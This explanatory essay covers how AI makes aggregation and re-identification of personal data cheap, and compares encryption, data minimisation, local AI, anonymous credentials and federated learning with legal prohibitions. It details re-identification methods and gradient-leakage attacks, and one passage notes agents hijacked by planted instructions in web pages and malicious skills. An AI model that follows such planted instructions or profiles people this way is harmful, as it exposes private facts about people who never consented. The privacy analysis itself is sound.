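# Privacy technology and legal prohibition as protections against AI-enabled data aggregation

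## How AI builds a profile from scattered data, and the two ways to limit it

Personal data is scattered across many organizations and websites. A phone company holds call records, a shop holds purchase records, a sports club posts its results, and a forum account stays online for years after its owner has forgotten it. *Aggregation* means combining separate pieces of data about a person into a profile that reveals more than any piece does alone. Facts that are harmless on their own become revealing when combined, which is called the *mosaic effect*.

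Advertisers, detectives and police forces aggregated data long before they had AI. AI systems can now read text, search the web and compare records cheaply enough for almost anyone to do the same. There are broadly two ways to limit this. Engineers can build *privacy-enhancing technologies* (PETs), such as encryption, which limit what others can learn from personal data. Legislatures and courts can impose a *conduct prohibition*, a rule that forbids an act such as buying, linking or searching data, whether or not it is technically possible.

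American courts took up the mosaic effect in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks on public roads, where anyone could have watched it pass. The Supreme Court decided the case on narrow grounds, but five justices joined opinions sympathetic to the mosaic theory. *A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law-review article on the case, defines this as the theory that people can reasonably expect privacy in a certain quantity of information even if they expect none in its individual parts. Before *Jones*, according to *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, courts had judged each step of an investigation separately.

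Profiling someone takes four steps: gather data, link the pieces about the same person, infer facts that none of them contains, and act on the result. As an invented example, Ruth Kessel is a hospital pharmacist who turned forty this year and lives in a city of a million people. A pharmacy chain is considering her for a job, and its recruiter asks an AI agent (a language model that can run searches and use other software by itself) to research her.

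### Gathering

What the agent can collect depends on who controls each source.

| Source | In Ruth's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| What she sends | Messages to her sister; posts in a pharmacists' forum under a pseudonym | Ruth until she sends it, then the recipient and the service in between |
| What her devices record | Her phone's location, hour by hour | The phone's maker, the network operator, the apps she installed |
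| What others publish about her | A running club's results, and its greeting on her fortieth birthday | The club |
| What brokers sell | Location histories from a weather app, filed under an advertising number and no name | The data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it |
| What governments hold | The voter roll, tax files, border crossings | Public agencies, within whatever law binds them |

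Ruth has less control over the data further down the table. She can decide not to send a message, and she can switch off a phone's location setting if she knows where to find it, but she did not write the club's greeting and has never heard of the broker. Brokers also acquire data recorded by apps, and government agencies buy from brokers. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists location, browsing history, financial transactions, social media posts and app usage among the data for sale. Governments also hold data that nobody knowingly gave them. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes how American foreign-intelligence programmes collect vast volumes of Americans' communications without a warrant.

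### Linking

The recruiter has Ruth's name and address from her application and her birth date from the club's greeting. The forum account is anonymous, but its author has complained about a flooded underpass, which places them in one district of the city, and has mentioned turning forty on a particular night shift. The author could be Ruth or another resident.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the city's 1,000,000 people live in that district, which leaves 10,000. If ages spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible birth dates, so the expected number of matches for an exact date is 10,000 / 29,200, or about 0.34. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the chance that a person with some combination of attributes is the only one in a population of *n* as (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1),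 where *p* is the share of people who have that combination. Here *p* is 1 in 2,920,000 and *n* is 1,000,000, so the chance is about 71%. A guess can also be right by luck when two people match, which raises the chance of a correct identification to about 85%. If the posts also reveal the author's sex, the chance that only one person matches rises from 71% to 84%.

The classic demonstration is Sweeney's (2000) *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, which used census figures to estimate that 87% of Americans were unique by five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Many states shared hospital records that omitted names but often kept those three fields. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had the same fields along with names. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birthdays made 365,000 possible combinations for the city's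 54,805 voters. Joining the voter list to hospital records attaches a diagnosis to a named voter. A combination of fields that identifies a person, though no single field does, is called a *quasi-identifier*. Joining the records is called *re-identification*, which means linking data without a name, or under a pseudonym, to the person it concerns.

The 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the count and found 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle could not explain the gap because Sweeney's method was not documented in enough detail. More usefully, he found that the share of unique people drops to 0.2% when the full date of birth is replaced with the year. If Ruth had written only that she was "about forty", her forum post would have been nearly useless to the recruiter.

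Matching someone on three facts can leave doubt when a dataset is incomplete, but a few more facts can remove nearly all of it. Data holders argue that a published dataset usually covers only some of the population, so a match may be wrong because someone outside the dataset shares the same details. Rocher and colleagues tested this argument on Sweeney's best-known case, the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. Under their model, her match on three facts had a 77% chance of being right. If the record had also included his number of children, five, the chance would have been 99.8%.

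Habits can identify people, just as demographics can. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. This is possible because each subscriber rated only a tiny fraction of all films, and few had a record similar to anyone else's. Ratings of obscure films help far more than ratings of blockbusters in identifying a subscriber, because fewer people have rated them.

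Movement data is sparse in the same way. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from one and a half million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest antenna, singled out 95% of them. Making the records less precise gave little protection. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so records ten times coarser keep about four fifths of their uniqueness.

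Critics answered that such figures come from small datasets, and that a person can't be singled out in a large enough population; one estimate put uniqueness at about 1% among some 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that four points were enough to single out 98% of people in a dataset of one million. Their model extrapolates to 93% among 60 million, though the lower bound they could prove is 22%. Even that lower bound exceeds the 5% maximum re-identification risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

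To put a name to a unique record, the linker needs a second source that overlaps with the first and includes the person's name. In Ruth's case, that source is the application form. One advertising number in the broker's file is recorded in her street on her nights off and at the hospital on the nights she works, so the agent now has her movements for a year.

### Inferring and acting

*Inference* means deriving a fact about a person that no source states. Ruth's phone was at an address that houses a fertility clinic on three weekday mornings. She used the forum account to ask colleagues how to swap early shifts. Her name dropped out of the club's race results in the spring. The agent combines these facts and reports that she is probably trying to have a child. Narayanan and Shmatikov did the same by hand for one matched Netflix customer, inferring a political orientation and a likely view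 of religion from the customer's film ratings.

The recruiter takes Ruth off the shortlist without giving a reason. The agent may have been right, or she may have been driving her sister to the clinic. Either way, she loses the job, and she cannot correct a record she does not know exists. A state that profiles people can deny them an immigration benefit, question them further at the border or put them on a watchlist. Just Security adds a reason to expect mistakes: an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one.

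### What AI changes

In 2010, a good private detective could have done all of this to Ruth in a week, if a client paid for it. Software could do parts of it, but the older tools linked datasets through a shared identifier such as a name or telephone number, and someone had to sort the material into categories first. A complaint about an underpass wouldn't have fit any of them. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can extract facts directly from the text of posts, transcripts and reports without anyone sorting them first.

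*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) identifies cost as what has changed. The models used the same signals that a skilled investigator would notice, at $1 to $4 a profile. Pseudonymous writers had relied on *practical obscurity*, the assumption that unmasking them was possible but too expensive to do broadly. At $4 each, trying to unmask all 10,000 people in Ruth's district costs $40,000. An analyst who once had to start with a suspect can also now start with an opinion and ask the system who in the dataset seems to hold it.

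Cheap identification is not necessarily accurate. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, distinguish three kinds of matching. Exact matching uses fixed attributes, as in Sweeney's work; sparse matching uses a few points out of many, as with phone locations; and robust matching uses machine learning to handle noisy or changing traces, such as faces and prose style. All three become less accurate as the pool of candidates grows, sometimes steeply. By their formula, a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000 will identify about 21% in a pool of 10,000. Matching by location has remained accurate in large populations, but matching by writing style has not. A success rate from a small trial is therefore a poor guide to how well a technique will work elsewhere unless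 the number of candidates there is known.

### Who might do it

A *threat model* is a statement of whom a protection is meant to stop, what that adversary can access and what they want. Without one, "secure" has no definite meaning. Four adversaries matter here.

A *stranger* is a private person, such as a stalker or a vengeful former partner, who has access to the public web and an AI subscription. A *company*, like Ruth's recruiter, can also use its own customer records and buy data from brokers. It wants to sell, set prices or screen people, and it has assets that a court can seize. An *outside attacker* breaks into systems or buys stolen data, often to write a scam tailored to the victim, and has already decided to ignore the law.

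A *government* can also buy and intercept data, and it alone can compel others to hand data over. It also writes the rules, including its own exemptions. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), which focuses on the United Kingdom, concludes that intelligence services appear to use AI on public and private data to gauge sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick targets. This conclusion is tentative because the campaign group had to work from leaked documents, procurement notices and the agencies' own guarded statements.

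### Barriers and prohibitions

A technical measure makes an act harder or impossible for everyone, while a prohibition leaves it possible but attaches consequences, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the exclusion of evidence at trial. If Ruth's weather app had kept her location on the phone, the broker would have had nothing to sell, and neither the recruiter nor the thief would have found anything. If a statute had instead forbidden employers to use brokers' location data, the file would still exist. The recruiter would have risked a fine by using it, but the statute would not have deterred the thief. However, the same statute could also cover the club's greeting and the forum posts, which encryption can no longer protect because they are already public.

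In their Netflix study, Narayanan and Shmatikov wanted to use public reviews from the Internet Movie Database to put names to the ratings, but the site's terms of service restricted automated collection. They complied, testing only a few dozen users and matching two. They noted that a real adversary might not comply.

There are five main positions on how to limit aggregation. Some engineers and privacy advocates would encrypt data, leave it on people's own devices or never collect it, so that nobody else can aggregate it. Others want the benefits of analysis without exposing the data, and would use methods that keep the raw records separate or make the results less precise. A third group distrusts privacy tools that make surveillance easier to accept and so extend it. A fourth would outlaw the conduct itself. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, from the Electronic Privacy Information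 Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, asks Congress to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need legal authority to obtain. A fifth group defends the analysis and would permit it under safeguards. They can cite government task forces that, as The Spokesman-Review reported, have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind without "open-source" data.

Some people hold both positions. Farzanehfar and colleagues showed that being one of 60 million people in a dataset does little to hide a person's identity. They recommended privacy engineering and possibly a ban on the uncontrolled release of individual records.

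## The case for keeping data out of reach: encryption, local storage and collecting less

Nobody can aggregate data they never obtain. People who make this argument trace it to the cypherpunks, programmers who set out in the early 1990s to protect privacy by writing cryptographic software and giving it away. Hughes was already concerned about aggregation in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), where he observed that when many parties talk in one forum, they can pool what each of them knows about somebody else. He thought a law against such talk would restrict speech too much, so he proposed that each party to a transaction should learn only what it needs to complete it. A newsagent who takes cash doesn't need the customer's name, and an email provider needs to know where to deliver a message and what to charge, but not the message's contents. Hughes did not expect organizations to offer this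 privacy out of goodwill, and wrote that "we must defend our own privacy if we expect to have any."

Signal, a nonprofit messaging service, keeps little data about its users, and American prosecutors repeatedly demand what it has. Signal (2026) published its answer to a subpoena from a federal grand jury in Washington, which had asked only when the accounts for 37 phone numbers were created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account. Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it supplied both times for the remaining six. A court order had also forbidden Signal to tell anyone about the subpoena for a year. Investigators could not learn more about those 37 people from Signal, though they may well have done so from phone companies or from their friends.

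The rules that protect stored data can change after people have handed it over. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2024), argues that companies "will ultimately comply with government mandates", whether the government is benevolent or wants to criminalize healthcare. Her example is a Nebraska mother who went to prison for two years after helping her daughter end a pregnancy in 2022. Meta had given law enforcement the pair's unencrypted Facebook Messenger messages, which became key evidence. The case shows how stored messages can be used against people, but it is a weaker example of the law changing, since Nebraska already banned abortion after twenty weeks when they wrote the messages.

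A service that holds no data has nothing to give up to any of the four adversaries in Ruth Kessel's story, including a government that exempts itself from its own privacy laws.

AI makes the argument more urgent because it makes old archives useful. Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024) reports that Whittaker asked an audience to imagine every email they had ever sent in a database that everyone could search. Until recently, most people's email was protected because nobody would read twenty years of it without a strong reason. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar point in a blog post quoted in The Daily Hodl's *Vitalik Buterin Says Rise of AI Means Need for Crypto Privacy* (2025): "AI is greatly increasing capabilities for centralized data collection and analysis". He later worried that people would volunteer the data. In *My self-sovereign / local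 / private / secure LLM setup* (2026), he wrote that just as encrypted messaging was becoming normal, the public was "normalizing feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI".

### How end-to-end encryption works

Encryption turns a readable message, the *plaintext*, into *ciphertext*, which only someone with the right key can turn back. Most websites and email services encrypt data on the way to their own servers and decrypt it there. The company can then read the data, and so can anyone who steals it or forces the company to hand it over. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the communicating devices hold the keys, so the service carries ciphertext it cannot read.

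Two phones must agree on a key even though the service carrying their messages can see everything they send. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution in 1976. It uses very large numbers, but small ones are enough to show how it works. Below, "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.

1. Ruth's phone and her sister's phone both use two public numbers, *p* = 23 and *g* = 5. The service knows them too.
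2. Ruth's phone picks a secret number, 6. It computes 5⁶ mod 23, which is 15,625 mod 23 = 8, and sends the 8.
3. Her sister's phone picks its own secret, 15. It computes 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 and sends the 19.
4. Ruth's phone raises the number it received to its own secret: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
5. Her sister's phone does the same: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both phones get 2 because both have raised 5 to the power 6 × 15, applying the exponents in opposite orders. The service has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. To get the 2, it would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8, a task called the *discrete logarithm problem*. With a modulus of 23, that takes at most 22 tries. Messaging apps use a variant based on elliptic curves, with around 10⁷⁵ possible secrets, and no publicly known shortcut makes the search feasible on an ordinary computer. The phones then turn the shared number into a key for a fast cipher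 such as AES, which encrypts their messages.

This arithmetic doesn't prove whose phone sent the 19. A dishonest service could send Ruth a number of its own, do the same to her sister, and sit in the middle reading everything. Signal and similar apps therefore show each user a code derived from both people's long-term keys. Unless the sisters compare their codes, they are trusting the service not to do this. If the codes match, nobody is in the middle.

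Signal's protocol, which other large messaging products have adopted, repeats the key exchange throughout a conversation. Signal calls the mechanism a ratchet because it turns only one way. Each new key depends on the old one and on a fresh secret, and nobody can compute the old key from the new one. Someone who copies the current keys from a user's phone can't use them to decrypt earlier messages, a property called *forward secrecy*. After the next exchange of fresh secrets, the intruder can't decrypt later messages either. The ratchet doesn't protect messages that are still readable in the phone's chat history.

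### What the service and the network still see

Delivery itself takes information. Data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, is called *metadata*, as distinct from the content. A messaging service that encrypts all content can still observe:

- the phone number or other identifier behind each account
- the account that should receive each message, and in most designs the sender's as well
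- the time and approximate size of each message
- each device's internet address, which gives a rough location
- when each account is online
- contact lists, group memberships and profile names, unless the service has designed its systems to hide these too

Encrypted messaging services differ most in how much user data they keep, so a subpoena can yield far more from one than from another. Signal has no access to users' contacts, groups or profile names. When a Californian grand jury asked it for names, addresses and correspondence, it could again supply only account-creation and last-connection times. WhatsApp also encrypts messages end to end, but an older comparison in Gizmodo listed names, locations, contacts and device identifiers among the data it gathered about its users.

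Metadata is revealing partly because people contact specialists. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell collected records of calls and texts, but not their content, from more than 800 volunteers. One volunteer had spoken to a cardiology group, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this volunteer had an irregular heartbeat, and found public information that supported the inference.

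*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), by Gegenhuber and colleagues at the University of Vienna, shows how far metadata can leak beyond an encrypted service. The researchers used the feature that tells people which of their contacts have an account. They submitted more than 100 million phone numbers an hour and confirmed 3.5 billion accounts, about 57% of which displayed a profile photograph to strangers. WhatsApp's encryption held throughout, and Meta has since limited such queries. But anyone who had already done the same quietly would have a directory matching faces to phone numbers, which an aggregator could use to link records about a large share of the world's population.

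An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider, sees even less than the service does, but can still learn something from the size and timing of encrypted packets, a technique called *traffic analysis*. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried it on chatbots in *Whisper Leak* (2025). A chatbot sends its answer piece by piece, and the lengths of the pieces and the time between them form a pattern. The researchers trained software to tell from these patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. For many of the 28 models they tested, the software separated that topic from other conversations almost perfectly, often scoring above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of identifications that are right) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are found).

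That score comes from a test in which the sensitive topic was fairly common. A harder test assumed one target conversation among 10,000 others. For many models, the software still made no false identifications when it flagged only the likeliest matches, but it then found just 5% to 20% of the targets. An eavesdropper could therefore identify some of the people asking about a fertility clinic but would miss most of them. In tests, adding random padding, grouping the pieces and injecting extra packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it.

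A stronger defence against traffic analysis is a *mixnet*, a chain of relays that collects messages from many users and shuffles them so that an observer cannot match incoming messages with outgoing ones. Buterin would route searches and other requests through mixnets by default. Mixnets add delay and need many users at once. If only a few people in Ruth's city use the network at night, shuffling their messages hides little.

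### Collecting less and deleting sooner

*Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. Engineers applying it start by asking where a computation has to happen. A weather app needs Ruth's location to show her the forecast, but it could download forecasts for the whole region and pick hers on the phone. Google has moved its maps' location history onto users' phones, which also affected police searches of that data. Anyone who wants such data must then approach people one at a time, which takes far more work than buying or subpoenaing one large file.

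When data has to reach a server, deleting it quickly can still limit what it reveals. An app that records one location an hour holds 8,760 points on a user after a year. If it deletes everything older than a week, it holds 168. That is still enough to identify someone, since four points identified most people in de Montjoye and colleagues' phone records. But deletion limits what someone linking the records can learn after identifying the person. If Ruth's three visits to the clinic's address were a fortnight apart, a week's records could never show more than one of them, and one visit to a building reveals very little. Deletion only helps if it happens before the weather app passes the records to a broker, because deleting the app's copy doesn't remove the broker's.

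AI itself can run locally. Buterin describes an attempt, in April 2026, to keep his files and his AI on his own machines. His usual model, a version of the openly available Qwen3.5, produced about 90 tokens (word fragments) a second on a laptop with an expensive graphics card. He finds anything below 50 annoying. A larger version would not fit on that laptop and ran at only about 20 tokens a second on his other machines. He also keeps up to a terabyte of downloaded reference material so that he can answer some questions without sending them to a search engine.

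The experiment worked for transcription, translation and summaries, but much less well for hard tasks. The model gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres, when the correct figure is 2,768. It also failed repeatedly on a piece of cryptographic code, until Buterin gave up and sent the problem to Claude, a commercial model that runs on its maker's servers. People with less patience and cheaper laptops will give up sooner. His compromise is to have the local model remove private details before it passes a question to a stronger remote model, or to use a remote model inside sealed hardware. Removing those details is difficult because a filter would miss ones like the flooded underpass, which seem harmless on their own but can reveal private information when combined with others.

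### Proving a fact without giving a name

Services often collect a person's identity when they need only one fact about them. A website that admits only adults, for example, needs only confirmation that Ruth is an adult. If it requires a photograph of her driving licence, it also collects her name, address and exact birth date, and a thief who breaks into its systems can get them too.

An *anonymous credential* can supply that yes. The licensing office checks Ruth's birth certificate once and issues a digitally signed credential to her phone, containing her birth date and tied to a secret number stored only on the phone. When the website asks for proof of age, the phone sends a mathematical proof instead of the credential itself. The proof shows that the phone holds both a credential signed by the office and the secret number tied to it, and that the birth date in the credential is at least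 eighteen years ago. The website checks the proof against the office's public key. In a well-designed scheme each proof looks different, so two websites cannot tell that they have dealt with the same person, and the office cannot match a proof to the credential it issued.

The phone does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose, using the key exchange above, that everyone has seen the number 8 and Ruth's phone has to prove that it knows the secret exponent, 6, without disclosing it.

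1. The phone picks a random number, 10, and sends 5¹⁰ mod 23 = 9.
2. The website replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The phone multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds the random number: 10 + 4 × 6 = 34. It sends the remainder after division by 22, which is 12. (Powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps when the modulus is 23.)
4. The website checks that 5¹² mod 23 equals 9 × 8⁴ mod 23. Both are 18, so it accepts.

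An impostor who doesn't know the 6 could guess the challenge in advance and choose a first number to suit it, but the guess would usually be wrong when there are astronomically many possible challenges. The website gains nothing it could not have made up alone, because it could pick the 4 and the 12 first and calculate a 9 to fit, and that record would look the same as a real one. Proof of age applies the same idea to a longer statement about a signature and a date.

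This withholds the exact birth date, a strong quasi-identifier. Golle found that almost nobody is unique once the year replaces the full date, and "over eighteen" fits even more people. But the website still receives Ruth's internet address, and a shop that sells her wine still needs a delivery address.

Credentials can also do harm if websites use them to keep out bots by allowing each person only one account. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks in ZK-based one-ID-per-person systems* quotes Buterin's objection that, even with zero-knowledge proofs, people may end up doing everything under "a single public identity". Ruth keeps her night-shift complaints under a pseudonym. If the forum allowed her only one account for life, everything she wrote there would accumulate under it, and a single slip would expose it all. In contrast, Buterin's own proposal for remote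 AI and other paid services would let users prove they have paid without an account name, and the service could not link two consecutive requests to one customer. A financial penalty would discourage abuse.

### AI assistants and the other person's phone

End-to-end encryption protects a message while it travels between two devices, but both devices display it in plaintext, so Ruth's sister can forward a message, show it to someone or hand her phone to the police. Signal can block screenshots on Ruth's own device, but Signal's *Screen Security* page warns that this doesn't stop the other person from taking them.

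The other person may not even know that a copy exists. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database. It withdrew the feature after an outcry and brought back a revised version a year later. Microsoft had exempted private browsing windows from Recall, but *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, reports that it gave messaging apps no comparable setting. Signal's developers instead used a copy-protection flag, meant for films, that makes the app's window appear black in any screenshot. The flag can also break screen readers, which some blind and partially sighted people depend on.

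AI agents go further than screenshots because they often have to read messages to do their work. An assistant arranging dinner with Ruth's sister has to read what her sister wrote. Encryption still keeps the messages from the network and the messaging service, even if an agent can read them before encryption or after decryption. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports Whittaker's argument that such an agent makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy, which goes too far. The damage depends on where the agent sends what it reads. If the text goes to a model in a company's data centre, the company holds a copy that can be subpoenaed, stolen or obtained by a later government, and those messages are as exposed as they would have been if Ruth had not used Signal.

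Keeping the agent on the device avoids that copy but doesn't prevent every leak. The Signal post describes a local model with broad permissions that scans a user's documents and builds a profile for advertisers. Strangers can also take over an agent by planting instructions in text it reads. Buterin cites a demonstration in which a web page made an agent called OpenClaw download and run a program. He also cites a finding that roughly 15% of the add-on "skills" security researchers had seen contained malicious instructions. Careless installation is another risk. CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found agents exposed on the internet with direct links to encrypted messaging.

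Engineering can address some of this. Buterin wrote software that lets his agent read his Signal messages and write to him freely, but the agent needs his approval to message anyone else. He also suggests that a model with access to private messages should have no access to the internet. Ruth could adopt these sensible rules, but she can't impose them on her sister's phone.

Governments can also demand access to messages on the devices that send or receive them. European proposals known as Chat Control would have required software to scan every message, photograph and video on people's devices. Signal objected that scanning before or after encryption defeats the purpose of encryption, since attackers could target the scanning system instead of the cipher. Britain targeted stored copies by ordering Apple to provide access to encrypted backups.

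### Records that other people hold

The recruiter could link Ruth to the forum account without anything from her phone, so the link would have been just as strong if she had encrypted every message and every app had kept her location on the phone. The agent would not have had the clinic's address, which supported the most damaging inference. But it would still have had the shift-swapping question and her disappearance from the race results, and a model that guesses on weak evidence might have drawn the same inference from those.

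Hughes acknowledged in 1993 that both parties to any dealing remember it and can speak about what they remember. He proposed giving the other party less to remember. This works with a shop but hardly works with an employer, a hospital or a tax office, which need to know whom they are dealing with. He also granted that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate, which is a large concession from a movement that wanted to rely on code.

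Among the movement's heirs, Whittaker has drawn the more radical conclusion. In her account, the campaigners who won the right to publish strong encryption in 1999 mistook it for privacy. Companies quickly used encryption to protect card payments, but the large providers left tools for private email out of their products, because advertising paid for the services and advertisers wanted the data. The leading firms had a strong incentive to encrypt the connection to their servers and read whatever arrived. She does not think individuals can fix this by choosing better apps. She sees encryption as a means and thinks the business model has to change. An advocate of legal prohibition could accept nearly all of that. The remaining disagreement with Hughes is over whether to trust a legislature with the job. Whittaker does not entirely trust one either, and spends much of her speech on bad legislation.

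### How long ciphertext lasts

An adversary who cannot read an encrypted message today can record it and try to decrypt it later, which security engineers call *harvest now, decrypt later*. In the toy exchange, anyone who saved the 8, the 19 and the encrypted messages, and later learned to solve for the 6, could compute the shared key and read everything. Changing keys often would not help, because the recording would contain every exchange and each could be solved the same way. An intelligence agency that taps cables may have such recordings, though the stranger and the recruiter are unlikely to.

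Quantum computers have been the usual reason for concern, since a sufficiently powerful one could solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly. *Post-quantum cryptography* replaces that problem with ones that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve efficiently. Signal first added a post-quantum step to the start of each conversation, and in October 2025 it announced a second upgrade that brings post-quantum secrets into the ratchet as the conversation continues. The main drawback is the amount of data exchanged. The older method adds 32 bytes to a message, while the new one exchanges two pieces of more than 1,000 bytes each.

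In 2026 AI became a second reason. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

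Later findings did concern cryptography in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies had reported them to the American government, which mentioned them on 2 December when it urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

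The post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. This suggests that older public-key methods, the family that includes Diffie and Hellman's exchange, are the ones affected, but the companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which recorded messages are at risk, or how soon. Publishing the methods would not always settle such questions quickly. Matthew Green (2026) explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that anyone can check a complete attack, like the one on a weakened HAWK, by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster needs expert review, even with a computer-checked proof, because someone has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

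Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined, backed the government's call and offered help to other organizations. Green thinks the timing is fortunate. He reasoned in July, before the later findings, that a new ability to break ciphers is most useful while the world is still choosing their replacements, provided that AI does not undermine all the hard problems at once (quoted in Willison, 2026).

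HAWK shows that a replacement can fail too. Signal has hedged against this by mixing the new post-quantum secrets with the old elliptic-curve ones, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. Neither of its upgrades protects conversations recorded before Signal installed them.

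## The case for computing without pooling data: federated learning, secure computation and sealed hardware

Encryption and local storage protect records by stopping other people from reading them, but some patterns are visible only across many people's records. Suppose a new blood thinner reacts badly with a common antibiotic in one patient in 20,000. A single hospital might see one case a year and attribute it to chance. Forty hospitals that pooled their records would notice the pattern, but they would also have created a file worth stealing, buying or subpoenaing.

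Many researchers, companies and regulators think the hospitals can get their answer without pooling their data. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) in AI, says PETs let organizations work together while sharing only the minimum data they need. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, urged organizations that share large amounts of personal data to consider adopting PETs within five years. In *Private AI Compute*, its announcement of a cloud service for sensitive data, Google promises to keep that data "isolated and private to you".

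All of these methods still require trust, whether in the other participants, a second company, the difficulty of a mathematical problem or the maker of a chip.

### Training on data that stays on the phone

*Federated learning* trains one shared model on many devices, which send model updates and keep the raw data. Google has used it to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard. Such a model consists of a great many numbers, its *parameters*, which together determine the word it suggests next. One round of training goes like this:

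1. The server picks some phones and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone runs the model on text its owner has typed. Where the model predicts the wrong word, the phone calculates how to change each parameter to get closer to the right one.
3. The phone sends those changes, called an *update*, and keeps the text.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and sends the new version out for the next round.

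If a model parameter is 500 and three phones send updates that would raise it by 3, 5 and 9, the server averages the increases to about 5.7 and sets the parameter to about 505.7. It repeats this for every parameter, over many rounds.

A thief who breaks into the server, or a prosecutor who subpoenas its contents, gets a model and perhaps some recent updates instead of years of users' typing. But the company that runs the server can read each update as it arrives, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

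The simplest case needs only division. Suppose a model makes a prediction by multiplying Ruth's night shifts this month (6) and her age (40) by one weight each and adding a constant. If the prediction is too high by 0.5, the standard training rule calculates each weight's change from the error times the input: 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the first weight and 0.5 × 40 = 20 for the second. The change to the constant comes from the error alone, 0.5. Anyone who sees the update can divide 3 and 20 by 0.5 and get back 6 and 40. (Phones usually scale all three numbers by the same factor, which cancels out.)

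Larger networks take more work to attack. As Oualha describes it, the attacker feeds made-up data to the model, computes the update it would cause and compares this with the real one. The attacker then adjusts the made-up data until the two updates nearly match, by which point the made-up data looks like the original. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han used this method to recover small images almost pixel for pixel from updates computed on up to eight images at once. A phone that trains on hundreds of messages before sending an update is a harder target because the update blends them all, but recovery could still succeed.

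### Adding numbers that the server cannot see

*Secure aggregation* gives the server in the example only what it needs, the total of 17. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a *mask*, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. Suppose the first and second phones share the mask 4, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 2.

| Phone | Holds | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
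| First | 3 | + 4 + 7 | 14 |
| Second | 5 | − 4 + 2 | 3 |
| Third | 9 | − 7 − 2 | 0 |

The server adds 14, 3 and 0 and gets 17. The masks cancel out because each is added once and subtracted once. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and let the sums wrap around, as on a clock, so each phone's message looks like a random number. The phones agree on their masks with the Diffie–Hellman exchange described earlier, using the server only to carry messages.

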